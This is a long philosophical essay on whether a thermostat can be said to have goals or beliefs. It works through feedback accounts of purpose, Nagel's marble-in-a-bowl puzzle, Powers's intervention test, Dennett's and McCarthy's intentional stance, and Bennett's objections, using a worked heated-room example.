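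Their medical example is more convincing. If a machine that follows a moving light overshoots badly, the light produces a stronger signal to turn back, the machine overshoots further the other way, and the swings grow until it misses the light altogether. Similarly, when a patient with damage to the cerebellum, a part of the brain, lifts a glass of water to drink, the hand swings more and more widely as the glass nears the mouth, and the water spills. Rosenblueth and colleagues suggest that the cerebellum's main job is to control the feedback in such movements. Experiments could refute this claim about bodies, which came from thinking about machines. The example supports the idea that people and machines use the same kind of control, but it assumes that the patient has a purpose.

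They also wanted to make the word "teleology" respectable again, after it had fallen out of favor for suggesting causes that come after their effects. Feedback needs no such causes. The current gap between the torpedo's course and the ship moves the rudder, just as the current temperature of the coil switches the heater. This part of their argument has held up well, so anyone who denies that thermostats have goals needs a reason other than backward causation.

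### The word inside the definition

The paper's account is circular because it explains goal-directed behaviour using feedback and defines feedback using a goal. By its definition, an object's behaviour is under feedback control when it is "controlled by the margin of error" at which the object stands with reference to a "relatively specific goal". The end of the paper defines the error again as the distance from "the final state interpreted as the purpose", which is circular in the same way.

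While attacking the paper, the philosopher Richard Taylor found a way to remove the word. In *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness* (1950), he notes that the same idea could be put by saying that the effects of an object's behaviour act back on the object to oppose whatever it is doing. This description fits the thermostat, because the heater warms the coil until the coil switches the heater off, and it doesn't require anyone to say what the room's temperature ought to be.

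Taylor's wording also distinguishes the normal thermostat from the reversed one. In the reversed wiring, the heater comes on when the room is warm, which makes the room warmer and keeps the heater on. This is positive feedback, so the room heats up to 30 °C or, if it starts cold, cools to the temperature outside. The difference between opposing a change and reinforcing it is physical, so we can detect it without knowing which temperature is right. The definition in terms of the best output couldn't distinguish the two wirings, since it gave both an agenda.

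However, many things oppose their own effects without seeming to have a goal. When current heats the filament of an old light bulb, the filament's resistance rises, which reduces the current. Few people would say the bulb is trying to reach a temperature. The definition of feedback is therefore circular if it includes the word "goal", and too broad to define purpose if it doesn't.

Taylor also objected that if behaviour is any change relative to the surroundings, a motionless object "behaves" whenever things move around it. He complained that the 1943 paper uses "correlation" once and never defines it, and he doubted that anyone could identify the goal of an inanimate thing without tacitly bringing in human purposes. Rosenblueth and Wiener replied in *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior* that he seemed to object emphatically to almost everything in their paper. They criticized him for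 never saying what he took purpose to be, and he accepted the criticism. His own account tied purpose to belief and desire, in a sense broad enough that a man can believe his chair will hold him without ever having thought about it.

*The Engineering of Purpose* takes one passage of the reply as an epigraph. A car follows a man along a road "with the clear purpose of running him down". Rosenblueth and Wiener ask what important difference it would make to our analysis of the car's behaviour if sense organs and controls guided the car instead of a driver. It would probably make none for the man on the road or for anyone predicting where the car will go next. But the example includes the purpose from the start. We know where the purpose comes from if there is a driver, but otherwise it may belong to whoever built the car and sent it out, and we can't tell from the car's path whether it is also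 the car's own. The example shows that the car can behave the same way with or without a driver, which Taylor did not need to deny.

### Whether feedback is there to be found

Wimsatt (1970), in *Some Problems with the Concept of 'Feedback'*, observed that critics of this view had mainly attacked the "black box" method and the word "teleological", while both sides accepted feedback more or less intuitively. He thought the concept deserved closer scrutiny.

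The room gives a reason to agree with him. Turn the heater off on a day when it is 5 °C outside, and the room's equation becomes

$$\frac{dT}{dt} = \frac{5 - T}{5}$$

with time in hours. Now imagine a perfectly insulated room with a machine that can heat and cool. It has a set point of 5 °C, and for every degree of difference between the set point and the reading, it changes the temperature by 0.2 degrees an hour. Its equation is the same, so both rooms trace the same curve from any starting temperature. One contains a feedback controller and the other contains nothing but air and leaky walls. We could even draw the leaky room as a loop, in which the temperature determines the heat loss and the heat loss changes the temperature.

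So the equation for the temperature doesn't determine whether the relevant kind of feedback is present. Somebody has to decide which parts of the situation count as separate things that influence each other. In the insulated room the choice is obvious, because the machine has a sensor and a motor joined by a wire. In the leaky room the division into "temperature" and "heat loss" exists mostly in the diagram. A defender of the feedback view can accept this and say that real feedback needs real parts, but then the view depends on the internal structure that Rosenblueth and colleagues meant to leave out.

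### The ball in the bowl

Philosophers of science raise the same difficulty with a puzzle about a marble in a bowl. When the marble is pushed up any side of the bowl, it rolls back and eventually settles at the bottom, unless the push knocks it out. If reliably returning to one state is enough to have a goal, the marble has a goal.

The philosopher Ernest Nagel wanted an account of goals that would include a governed steam engine and exclude the marble. According to Bedau's *Goal-directed systems and the good*, Nagel began with two features of goal-directed behaviour, persistence and plasticity. A system is persistent if, within limits, it adjusts when something threatens to prevent the outcome, and plastic if it can reach the outcome by different paths or from different starting points. The marble has both features, and so does a room whose heater is always on, since its temperature returns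 to 30 °C after somebody opens a window and shuts it again.

Nagel admitted that a definition this loose would apply to almost every process and so be superfluous. He added the requirement that the variables governing the system be independent, meaning that, within limits, any value of one at a given moment is compatible with any value of the others. This excludes a marble in an ideal bowl, because the marble's position fixes the force that pushes it back.

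It is less clear which variables have to be independent in a more complicated system. Bedau works through the possibilities and thinks each fails:

| Requirement | Why Bedau rejects it |
|---|---|
| At least two independent variables govern the system | A pendulum on a rubber band that stretches with the local temperature satisfies it |
| At least two independent forces restore the state | A steel pendulum above a magnet satisfies it |
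| Those forces are also coordinated | It excludes the kidneys and muscles that keep blood at about 90% water |
| The disturbing forces are independent of the restoring ones | It excludes most systems that really have goals |
| The same, apart from any balance that the system itself brings about | A marble in a bowl satisfies it |
| The causal link between disturbance and restoration is not simple and direct | A sufficiently elaborate pendulum satisfies it |

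A working thermostat shows the problem with the fourth requirement. The disturbance and the response are far from independent because the thermostat works, so anyone who knows the temperature outside can calculate how much of the time the heater runs.

Nagel's best version is therefore the fifth, which he explained with Watt's governor. If somebody unhitches the governor from the engine, its arms can be in any position at any engine speed. The two vary together only because the machine connects them, not because of a law of nature alone. Likewise, if we cut the wire between the coil and the heater, the heater can be on or off at any temperature.

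Bedau replies that we can take a bowl apart too. If we shatter it or slice off its sides, the forces on the marble no longer balance, so the marble's return also depends on how somebody arranged the parts. He is right that Nagel's wording fails to exclude the marble. But cutting the thermostat's wire leaves a coil that still bends and a heater that still heats, and an electrician could reconnect them the other way round. Slicing off the sides of the bowl removes what pushed the marble back. We could revise Nagel's requirement to say that the part that restores the state must still be able to work when its link to the disturbance is broken.

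This revision excludes the marble, the light bulb, and the pendulum above its magnet. It includes the thermostat, the governor, and the toilet tank, whose valve would still work by hand if the float fell off. This will not satisfy people who find it absurd that a toilet tank has a goal, but the feedback view cannot separate the tank from the thermostat because both work the same way.

Bedau explains the puzzle by saying that the marble's return to the bottom is of no value to anything. He imagines a creature that keeps its balance with a marble-like organ inside a bowl-like one, and people who use a marble in a bowl to check whether a surface is stable. In both cases the marble moves exactly as it did before, but it now has a function and belongs to a system with goals. If he is right, no condition on the feedback loop alone can be enough for a goal. Hans Jonas similarly objected that a machine's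 feedback serves no need of the machine's own. However, the marble used to check a surface is a weaker example than the organ, because it shows only that a marble, like a hammer, can serve somebody's goal, which nobody doubted.

### Testing by pushing

The arguments so far have been about which descriptions fit, but William Powers, a control engineer who turned to psychology, offered an experiment. He thought psychologists had wasted the promise of cybernetics, and in *Quantitative Analysis of Purposive Systems* (1978) he listed their blunders, which included dismissing control theory as a mere machine analogy and failing to describe control from the behaving system's point of view. For a thermostat, that means describing control in terms of the temperature at its coil, because the room can affect the thermostat only through the coil.

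In his test for a controlled variable, an experimenter guesses which variable the system is controlling and works out how much a disturbance would change it if nothing opposed the change. The experimenter then causes the disturbance and measures the actual change. If the variable changes much less than predicted, the experimenter looks for whatever is opposing the change and checks that the opposition stops when the system can no longer sense the variable.

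Suppose we find a room at an average of 20 °C on a day when it is 5 °C outside, with the heater running 60% of the time. We don't know whether a thermostat or a timer is switching it. Three interventions would tell us:

| Intervention | Timer fixed at 60% | Thermostat |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes 0 °C outside | Room falls to 15 °C | Heater goes to 80%, room stays near 20 °C |
| Somebody brings in a second heater worth 5 degrees | Room rises to 25 °C | Heater goes to 40%, room stays near 20 °C |
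| Somebody seals the sensor in a box at 22 °C | Nothing changes, as the timer has no sensor | Heater stays off, room falls to 5 °C |

In the first row, the temperature was predicted to fall by 5 degrees but did not fall, so something must be opposing the cold. The second row shows that it also opposes warmth, within limits. The third shows that the opposition depends on the temperature at the coil.

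Watching the room would be a poor substitute for intervening. The heater runs more on cold days and the room stays at 20 °C, so an observer who looked only for correlations might conclude that the heater has no effect on the room. Economists call this problem Milton Friedman's thermostat. Good control hides the connection between the heater's activity and the room's temperature, and the third intervention reveals it.

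The disturbance also has to last. After half an hour at 0 °C, the room with the timer has lost only

$$5\,(1 - e^{-0.5/5}) \approx 0.48 \text{ °C}$$

which is less than the thermostat's own slack of half a degree. An impatient experimenter would conclude that the timer was controlling the temperature too. After five hours the loss is about 3.2 degrees, and the mistake is harder to make.

Some things pass the early steps without controlling anything. A well-stirred bucket of ice and water stays at 0 °C in a warm kitchen, even near the oven, as long as there is ice left, because the melting ice absorbs more heat when more comes in. The bucket fails the sensing step because it has no sensor that we could seal in a box while leaving the ice free to keep cooling the water. The marble fails for the same reason. Whether it "resists" a push depends on the comparison, since it moves less than it would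 on a flat table but exactly as much as the shape of the bowl predicts. Measurements of resistance therefore can't settle whether something is controlling anything, but the sensing step can, and it tests for the same thing as the revised form of Nagel's requirement.

Powers's test keeps the explanation from being circular, because the claim "It is controlling the temperature near 20 °C" predicts the results of interventions that nobody has tried yet. The test also avoids the words "error" and "correction", and it doesn't imply that every system has a goal.

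The test does not remove the circularity between goals and beliefs, because the same behavior can still fit a different goal combined with a wrong reading. The test also doesn't supply a standard of success. Bedau notes that this whole approach treats a defective system as one directed at the wrong state. If a bent coil makes a thermostat hold the room at 14 °C, the test shows that it controls the temperature near 14 °C very well. The owner calls it broken, but nothing in the feedback loop identifies it as broken.

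### Later versions

Writers on artificial intelligence have returned to the idea that a goal is where a system ends up despite disturbances. In 2020 Alex Flint, who works on AI alignment, defined an optimising system as one that tends to move towards a small set of target configurations from anywhere in a much larger set, even if it is perturbed along the way. The definition doesn't require separating the optimiser from what it optimises. A room with a thermostat qualifies, and its targets are the states in which the room is between 19.5 and 20.5 °C. The marble and its bowl also qualify, so although the definition describes robust settling well, it is doubtful as a definition of having a goal.

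*Feedback is central to agency*, an online essay, takes a view closer to that of Rosenblueth and colleagues. It describes agents as devices whose behaviour depends on its own consequences and that steer the system around them towards a target configuration in "a wide variety of possible environments". The essay calls a thermostat an adaptive system. A self-driving car that simulates many plans before choosing one is a "two-level" adaptive system, because the search for a plan is a feedback process inside the larger one that moves the car. In such a car we can separate perception from planning, and the essay treats beliefs as a by-product of that separation. As far as anyone knows, a tree has no internal search, but it redirects its growth when something blocks the light and moves its roots when the water moves.

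This suggests a partial answer to the circle of goals and beliefs. If a system needs separate machinery for perceiving and planning before it can have beliefs, then a thermostat may have a target but no beliefs. We would not have to choose between saying it "wants 20" and saying it "wants 17 and reads 3 too low". But "target" then means much less than "goal" does for a person, who can aim at a warm room while being wrong about how warm it is.

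*The Road to Wanting*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, also returns to the example of the ball, using a rock instead. A rock that rolls downhill doesn't behave as if it wanted to be lower. One that kept changing course to get out of high ravines would, because it would show "robust and dynamic steering" towards the bottom. The piece then offers the thermostat as one of the simplest mechanisms that does something "wantlike". But a thermostat, unlike the imaginary rock, responds to changes in the weather without being able to overcome obstacles to its usual means. If the heater breaks, the contact stays closed indefinitely and the thermostat does nothing else.

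The psychologist Tomasello (2025) describes some organisms in *Agency and Intentionality* as "feedback control systems that pursue goals", which also make informed decisions about how to pursue those goals in their situation and monitor whether it works. A thermostat has a feedback loop, but it makes no such decisions unless choosing between on and off counts as one. In a second 2025 paper, *How to make artificial agents more like natural agents*, Tomasello argues that studying how agency evolved in animals could help attempts to make AI more human-like. According to *Goal-Directed Agency*, a summary of his position in You On AI Field Guide, a thermostat is closer to a goal-directed agent than a large language model is, because it compares a perceived temperature with a goal state and acts on the difference, while the model only responds to prompts.

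If the feedback loop is what matters, a thermostat's simplicity doesn't count against it, so this ranking is less odd than it sounds. But the ranking applies only to a model that answers once and stops. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* (2026) describes agents that engineers build by adding tools and supporting software to a model trained to predict text, so that it can control something by acting on it and responding to the result.

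Tomasello and colleagues had used the thermostat as an example. Perner and Doherty replied that we can describe an organism as having a goal even if no explicit representation of that goal directs its behaviour, as with plants that turn towards the light. They granted that a thermostat can recognise when a goal has been met, but this doesn't settle whether a representation of the goal also directs what it does.

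If any part of the thermostat represents the goal, it is the lever. The lever determines the temperature at which the room settles, much as the shape of a bowl determines where a marble settles, but it would be strange to say that the bowl represents its own bottom. The case for the lever is stronger because we can move it without adjusting the heater, the coil or the room, and the room then settles at a different temperature. The lever is therefore a separate part with a role in the loop, whether or not that role is to represent anything.

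## The view that an agenda is a useful way to describe a system

If an agenda is part of how we describe a device and isn't one of the device's parts, we don't have to decide whether the lever represents a temperature. "It wants the room at 20 °C" is good to the extent that the description helps the people who use it. John McCarthy and Daniel Dennett both developed versions of this view in the 1970s, McCarthy while trying to build intelligent programs and Dennett while trying to understand what it is to believe something.

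### When McCarthy allows mental words

In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, McCarthy considers it legitimate to ascribe a belief or a goal to a machine when doing so gives the same information about the machine as it would about a person, and useful when it helps people understand, predict, repair or improve the machine. Ascription is most straightforward for machines whose workings we know, such as thermostats, but most useful for those whose workings we hardly know. McCarthy begins with thermostats because their simplicity makes it clear what an ascription involves.

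McCarthy ascribes one goal to his thermostat, that the room should be OK, and three possible beliefs: the room is too cold, too hot, or OK. When it believes that the room is too cold or too hot, it sends the furnace a message. He ascribes no other beliefs to it, even about whether the heat is on. He doesn't claim that it understands the concept "too cold", because the structure of the sentence "The room is too cold" belongs to our language.

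McCarthy's claim is limited, because he ascribes mental qualities one at a time. He declines to argue with people who say that a machine must have some further quality before it can have any mental qualities. He also doesn't ascribe beliefs to a machine just because it is complex. Cars are more complex than thermostats, but he finds it hard to ascribe beliefs or goals to them, presumably because the driver steers them.

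McCarthy lists six reasons for ascribing beliefs to a program even when we have its complete listing. For example, the program's present state may be hidden, or a simulation might run a billion times too slowly. Hardly any of these reasons apply to a thermostat, whose state we can see by looking at the contact. But thermostats come in many kinds, and McCarthy points out that the beliefs we ascribe to them vary less than their mechanisms do. We can say "it thinks the room is too cold" whether the thermostat uses a bent coil or a microchip.

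### Three stances

Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, describes three strategies for predicting what a thing will do. From the physical stance, we use the laws of physics and what we know about the thing's materials. From the design stance, we ignore the materials and assume it will work as designed. Almost anyone can predict when an alarm clock will ring by looking at its face, without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. If somebody fills the clock with liquid helium, we have to go back to the physical stance. McCarthy (1989), in *Review of three books by Daniel Dennett*, took Dennett's main point to be that the design stance is more than an abbreviation of the physical one, because a maker can change the mechanism without the user noticing.

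From the intentional stance, we work out which beliefs the thing ought to have as a rational agent, given its situation and its purpose, and which desires it ought to have. Then we predict that it will act to further those desires in the light of those beliefs. Here is how each stance might lead us to expect the heater to come on in a cold room:

| Stance | Reasoning |
|---|---|
| Physical | The two metals shrink by different amounts as they cool, so the coil bends until it touches the screw and current flows |
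| Design | A thermostat set to 20 °C turns the heater on when the room is colder than that |
| Intentional | It wants the room at 20 °C and believes that the room is at 18 °C |

Dennett claims that any system whose behaviour the intentional strategy predicts "reliably and voluminously" is a believer in the fullest sense of the word. The strategy works on people, most other mammals, and even clams. It also works on a chess computer that won't take a knight because doing so would lose it a rook. An electrician once told Dennett that lightning always wants the best way to ground but sometimes gets tricked into taking the second best. Dennett admits that some of these cases are metaphors, or worse, but he thinks we would never finish separating real believers from as-if believers unless somebody decreed an answer.

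In a memoir for Philosophy Now, he was more cautious and used quotation marks when he wrote that a thermostat "wants" to maintain a temperature and updates its "belief" about the current one.

### Beliefs and goals as a package

With the intentional stance, we deal with the circle between goals and beliefs by ascribing both at once. *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* gives criteria for judging a whole set of ascriptions. The beliefs should be as consistent as possible, change sensibly as information comes in, and make the machine's behaviour look fairly rational given its goals. We should ascribe no more beliefs than we need to account for what the machine does, so we ascribe none to a stone that never does anything. We then test the whole set by its predictions, just as we tested force and mass together with the trolleys.

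Prediction alone cannot settle what a thermostat wants, though, because "wants 20 °C and reads correctly" and "wants 17 °C and reads 3 degrees too low" predict the same switching. Dennett's rule for choosing between them is to credit a system with the relevant truths it has been in a position to learn, and to ascribe a false belief only when we can tell a special story about how it arose. Without such a story, we should say that the thermostat reads correctly and wants 20 °C. The assumption of rationality also rules out describing the thermostat as hating 20 °C but always picking the worse option. Dennett's rule and the rationality assumption are explicit examples of the normative assumptions that Armstrong and Mindermann said observers need.

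McCarthy compares the procedure to breaking a cipher. We guess the cipher and the message together, and accept a guess that turns the text into something plausible. We can't usually prove that no other solution exists, but a second one almost never turns up unless the text is very short. A formula of Claude Shannon's, which McCarthy copied into his draft review, gives the length at which a second solution becomes unlikely:

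$$U = \frac{\log_2 K}{R}$$

A codebreaker needs about $U = \log_2 K / R$ letters to find the key, where $K$ is the number of possible keys and $R$ is the redundancy of the language in bits per letter. A cipher that consistently swaps each letter for another has 26! keys, and $\log_2 26!$ is about 88. If English has a redundancy of roughly 3.2 bits per letter, the codebreaker needs about 28 letters. There are only four ways to wire a thermostat with two readings and two outputs, so someone who knows everything it does has learned $\log_2 4$, or 2 bits.

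Dennett borrows the comparison to argue that rival interpretations of a person are possible in theory but hardly matter in practice. But somebody wrote the secret message, so one solution is right even if the codebreaker can't tell which. Dennett doesn't think this has to be true of beliefs. If two interpretations do equally well, and better than all others, he sees no further fact about which one is correct. On his view, we aren't missing a fact if we can't discover whether the thermostat "really" wants 17 °C.

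In his recipe, we work out what the thermostat wants from its purpose. This does no harm as a first guess that predictions can overturn, though it may look like the old circularity. We would guess that a thermostat with reversed wiring wants the room at 20 °C, and the guess would fail as soon as its heater went off in a cold room. However, we could then say either that the device wants the room away from 20 °C or that it is broken. Both fit its behavior, and under the recipe we would choose "broken" only because we know what shops sell thermostats for.

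### What the words do for somebody with a cold house

McCarthy's best example of the usefulness of mental words comes from his own heating system. When it was too hot upstairs, he wondered whether the upstairs thermostat mistakenly believed it was too cold there, or the furnace's thermostat mistakenly believed the water was too cold. Neither thermostat was mistaken. A controller had tried to turn off the hot water but couldn't, because a valve was stuck.

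We can sort faults in our room the same way. Suppose it is 5 °C outside, the owner wants 20 °C, and the room stays at about 14 °C.

| Fault | What the owner sees | Description in mental words |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody knocked the lever to 14 | Heater on 36% of the time, lever at 14 | It wants 14 °C |
| The coil is bent and reads 6 degrees too high | Heater on 36% of the time, lever at 20 | It wants 20 °C and thinks it has it |
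| The heater has weakened and adds only 9 degrees | Heater always on, lever at 20 | It is trying to reach 20 °C and can't |

The owner can use the descriptions in the last column to work out where to look, whether the wall unit contains a coil or a chip. But the first two rows differ only in where the lever points on a scale meant for the owner. McCarthy acknowledges this sort of dependence on the user. He would say that a thermostat with cut wires still knows whether the room is too cold, because saying so helps us fix it. He justifies this by saying that we are entitled to distinguish, in our language, between a broken control system and a collection of parts.

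In *Comments on Dennett's True Believers* (1979), John McCarthy observed that people often know things about a thermostat that they can best express in intentional terms, even though repairmen combine the design and physical stances. He compared calling a thermostat intentional to admitting 1 or 2 to the number system. He thought Dennett demanded too complete a set of beliefs and goals, perhaps to win over sceptics, and that this was like starting the numbers at 2 to convince people that numbers make sense.

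The comparison between the thermostat and the number 1 is good, but it assumes that the thermostat follows the same rules as more complex systems. We count 1 as a number because we can add it and multiply by it like any other. Beliefs combine to produce new beliefs, but McCarthy concedes that his thermostat does no reasoning. Someone who thinks inference is essential to belief could accept the comparison and still deny that the thermostat has beliefs. The case for saying it has a goal is stronger, because the goal at least combines with each of the three beliefs to produce the right message.

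### Settling it by experiment

The biologist Michael Levin argues in *Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere* (2022) that experiments should determine how much agency a system has, because philosophy can't settle it. Experimenters should try different kinds of model and see which lets them predict and control the system most efficiently. The answer may change with new data, and it depends partly on the observer. Levin would also drop Dennett's quotation marks, because he sees no absolute difference between knowing and "knowing".

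His example of a pigeon shows why this view is attractive. Someone could train a pigeon to tell videos of dancing from videos of martial arts without knowing how its brain works, just as people trained animals for thousands of years. Nobody in our lifetimes will manage to get the same result by controlling its neurons one by one. Treating something as a learner can also suggest new experiments. Researchers tested models of gene regulatory networks, in which genes switch one another on and off, and found that the models could learn associations.

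The same test excludes a thermos flask. It keeps hot drinks hot and cold drinks cold, but Levin doesn't say that it knows which to do, since no theory of the flask's mind improves on thermodynamics. A thermostat falls somewhere between the flask and the pigeon, since the flask has nothing like the thermostat's lever. But a tenant who thinks "left is warmer" controls the room as well as one who thinks "left makes it want more warmth", so the experiment gives us no reason to prefer the second tenant's theory.

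Another of Levin's reasons for including the thermostat is that true goals, whatever they are, must have evolved from minimal versions. He thinks a simple circuit for keeping something steady is a good candidate for the "hydrogen atom" of goal-directed activity. He adds that nobody has found a sharp line between real goals and mere physics. But the lack of a sharp line doesn't put everything on the same scale. For example, there is no exact minute when dusk becomes night, but noon is not even slightly night. Levin also says that a kind of minimal goal-directedness runs through all of physics, which would include the flask again. His experimental test, rather than this argument, keeps the view from becoming trivial.

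### The lectern

Dennett raises the objection that his own view is trivial. The lectern in his lecture room could be described as believing that it is at the centre of the civilised world and wanting above all to stay there. A rational agent with that belief and desire would stay put, as the lectern does. If this is enough to make the lectern an intentional system, then anything is one.

He answers that ascribing a belief and a desire to the lectern doesn't help us predict anything we couldn't already predict. We knew that the lectern would do nothing, and we made up the belief and desire to fit. With people and animals, and often with computers, the intentional strategy is the only practical way to predict what they will do.

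We could also test the lectern by pushing it. If it wanted to stay where it was, we might expect it to resist or come back, and it does neither. Replying that it wants to come back but can't move itself would again be fitting the story to the facts. Saying that the thermostat wants 20 °C is more useful, because it correctly leads us to expect more heating on a colder day.

But the rule "on below 19.5, off above 20.5" leads us to expect the same thing. That rule comes from the design stance and also leaves out the coils and chips. Someone who knows it learns nothing more about the heater from being told what the thermostat wants, and may even be misled. An agent who wanted a room at 20 °C and saw that the heater had broken would light a fire or call somebody. To avoid predicting that the thermostat will do the same, we have to attribute to it very few beliefs and no other means of acting,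 and we find out how few by looking at its wiring. This is uncomfortably close to what we did with the lectern, although describing the thermostat this way does lead to predictions that could fail.

Dennett partly accepts this. He calls the intentional interpretation of a simple thermostat "a handy and largely innocuous crutch" for people without much mechanical aptitude, and says that engineers can do without it. So if ascribing an agenda has to tell us something new, a thermostat would have an agenda for a tenant but not for an engineer. Dennett thinks it would be intolerable for something to be a believer from one person's point of view but not from a cleverer person's. He therefore says that we can choose whether to adopt the intentional stance, but that whether it would succeed is perfectly objective.

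This makes the thermostat count as having an agenda again for every observer, but it might do the same for the lectern, because "it will stay put" is an objectively successful prediction too. To exclude the lectern for every observer, we need to compare the intentional description with the best rival description, even if a particular observer doesn't know the rival. Orseau and colleagues make a comparison of this kind in *Agents and Devices*, where the thermostat is a borderline case. Bennett thinks the comparison favors the rival description of the thermostat.

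### Whether a useful description can be a fact

The philosopher Robert Nozick took the point about clever observers further by imagining Martians to whom we are as simple as thermostats are to engineers. They predict the stock market by following every particle on Wall Street, without referring to anyone's beliefs. If being a believer just means being useful to treat as one, it seems that we are not believers from the Martians' point of view.

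Dennett replies that the Martians would be missing something real. When a broker orders 500 shares of General Motors, the Martians can predict every movement of his fingers and vocal cords. But countless other movements, or another broker, would have had the same effect on the market. If they don't see this, they have missed a pattern, even if all their predictions come true. In another example, an Earthling overhears a woman on the telephone with someone who is coming home within the hour with the boss and a bottle of wine, and predicts that a car will arrive carrying two people and a bottle. A Martian can predict this too, but only by calculating the whole journey, including the braking that prevents a collision five miles away, so the Earthling's success looks like magic to him.

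A heated room has a pattern of this sort. It stays near 20 °C whatever the sequence in which the heater switches on and off, and whether the thermostat uses a coil or a chip. A Martian who followed all the molecules but didn't notice this pattern would have missed a fact about the room.

This fact need not be about wanting. Dennett compares the broker's order to a spark plug. Various devices would fit the socket and run the engine equally well, and someone who doesn't realise this hasn't understood engines. Yet nobody concludes that a spark plug wants to ignite the fuel. So a pattern can be real, and independent of any particular mechanism, without being a pattern of beliefs and desires. Dennett makes a stronger claim about human behaviour, that some of its patterns can be described only from the intentional stance. We can describe the thermostat's pattern from the design stance, so his reply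 to Nozick supports attributing beliefs and desires to people much better than it supports attributing them to thermostats.

The philosopher Stephen Stich doubts that this view credits even people with beliefs in the ordinary sense. *Dennett on Intentional Systems* (Stich 2011), a reprinted essay, quotes earlier work in which Dennett called beliefs "idealized fictions" that we use in calculations to predict action. Dennett also said that ascribing beliefs implies nothing about what is inside the believer, so two robots with quite different programs have the same beliefs if they act alike. Stich recognizes the advantage for Dennett that no discovery about the brain could show that people believe nothing. But he thinks Dennett gives up too much for it, because the calculation assumes an ideally rational agent and people aren't ideally rational.

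Stich's example is a boy at a lemonade stand who gives him 2 cents too little change. The obvious explanation is that the boy is not very good at sums yet. But an ideally rational agent can't be bad at sums, so it would have to want the 2 cents or believe that a quarter is worth 23. Dennett says that we start by assuming perfect rationality and revise downwards, and that in cases such as self-deception there may be no fact about exactly what somebody believes. Stich replies that nothing is unclear about what a man believes when he has miscalculated his bank balance, and he seems right about that. The objection hardly applies to a thermostat, though. Dennett's ideal fits a thermostat better than it fits us because a thermostat does no sums that it could get wrong.

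Another of Stich's points does affect the thermostat. Evolution favours useful beliefs, which needn't be true. An animal that falls ill once and then avoids every similar food may do very well while being wrong about most of them. Suppose a frost thermostat comes on at 5 °C to protect pipes that freeze at 0 °C. Perhaps it wants to keep the pipes above freezing and falsely believes they are about to freeze. Or perhaps it reads the temperature correctly and wants a margin of 5 degrees. A sensible designer could have meant either, so we can't assume that a well-designed device has true beliefs. This makes Dennett's way of choosing between interpretations less secure.

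A thermostat's goal may be a fact rather than a fiction. The average temperature of a room has to be calculated and can't be found by searching the room, but a figure given for it can still be wrong. Similarly, the goal could be a fact about how the thermostat behaves over many days and in many kinds of weather, though not one of the things that push the switch. "It came on because it wants 20 °C" would then mean that this evening's switching fits the usual pattern. That is a real explanation, since the heater might have come on for some other reason, such as a short circuit, but it doesn't explain how the coil and the wiring produce the pattern.

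In *Comments on Dennett's True Believers*, McCarthy suggests that Dennett's justification may be "overly pragmatist" and asks for more analysis of how physical systems represent beliefs. Dennett says that someone can accept the pattern in behaviour while doubting that there is a matching pattern inside the head. His short answer to why the intentional strategy works on a thermostat is that the thermostat was designed so that people could easily understand and manipulate it that way. He credits evolution for the strategy's success with people. John Searle doesn't think that a machine's performance counts as having beliefs, but he could accept Dennett's explanation of the thermostat because it only requires the designer to want something.

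## The view that a simple mechanism leaves an agenda nothing to explain

Dennett thought that engineers didn't need to attribute desires to a thermostat, but he still counted it among the systems that have them. Bennett (1993), in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, agrees with much of this but denies that a thermostat has desires. He argues that a goal has to explain something, and that a thermostat's goal can't, because one simple mechanical rule already covers everything the device does. He thinks an animal that behaved as simply would have no goals either, so his objection doesn't depend on the thermostat being made of metal or designed by somebody.

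### Doing what the goal requires

The argument has a forerunner in *The Explanation of Behaviour* (1964) by the philosopher Charles Taylor (not the Richard Taylor who criticised the 1943 paper on feedback). According to Charles Taylor's formula, behaviour B has a goal G if B occurs because the situation requires B for G to come about. A cat runs to the kitchen because, at that moment, it has to run there to be fed. The situation already requires the run before the cat sets off, so the cause doesn't come after its effect.

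In a room at 18 °C, a thermostat seems to fit the formula, since its contact closes and closing is what it takes to get the room back to 20 °C. But the formula also requires that the contact close because closing is what it takes. Suppose an installer mistakenly connects the contact to a cooling unit as strong as the heater, and it is 5 °C outside and 18 °C in the room. By the room's equation, the room will be at 11.1 °C in an hour if the contact closes and at 15.6 °C if it stays open. Getting near 20 °C now requires an open contact, but the contact still closes because the coil is cold, regardless of the effect on the room.

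Koons (1998) describes Charles Taylor's approach, and Wright's after him, as a kind of higher-order causation, in which the fact that one thing causes another is itself a cause. Somebody connected the heater to the coil because the heater can warm the room. The heater's power to warm the room is therefore a cause of this kind in the thermostat's history, but it is not one of the causes that move the coil on a particular evening.

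Most animals would not satisfy the formula either. Bennett (1983), in *Cognitive ethology*, imagines a situation rigged so that an animal gets food only if it lies down and stands up three times in quick succession. No animal will do this to get the food without some way of finding out that it must. He therefore adds that the animal must "register" this information, using a word he chose to cover states simpler than belief. A system then has G as a goal if it reliably does whatever it registers as a way of bringing G about, so long as it is able to.

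With this amendment, the thermostat qualifies again. Nothing informed it about the cooling unit, so we can say that it "thinks" closing the contact will warm the room, and closes it for that reason. Bennett grants that a thermostat has this "bare skeleton" of wanting and thinking. He doesn't grant it to a vending machine, the philosopher Ned Block's simple model of something that wants coins, because nothing the machine does gets coins into it. So if the thermostat has no goal, it must be for some other reason.

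### Two hungry animals

Bennett imagines an aquatic animal that waves its tentacles and brings them towards its mouth whenever it detects a trace of a certain chemical. This may well get it food, but we can say when and how it moves without mentioning food.

His other animal seeks food in many ways. It runs, climbs, digs and swims, and it follows smells on some occasions and sounds on others. No single stimulus or set of muscles is involved every time. The situations are alike in that the animal can do something in them that will bring it food, and the movements are alike in that they bring it food. Without mentioning food, we could list the stimuli and the movements but couldn't say what connects them.

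| | What the inputs have in common | What the outputs have in common |
|---|---|---|
| Tentacled animal | One chemical in the water | One movement of the tentacles |
| Food-seeking animal | Something it can do will bring food | Each is a way of getting food |
| Thermostat | Air at the coil below 19.5 °C | The contact closes |

The unity condition is that we may ascribe a goal to an animal only when we have to define its inputs by what they indicate and its outputs by what they tend to achieve. Bennett, in *Folk-Psychological Explanations*, calls such inputs an evidential kind and such outputs an instrumental kind. When we can instead define the inputs by what reaches the animal and the outputs by how it moves, he calls them a sensory kind and a motor kind.

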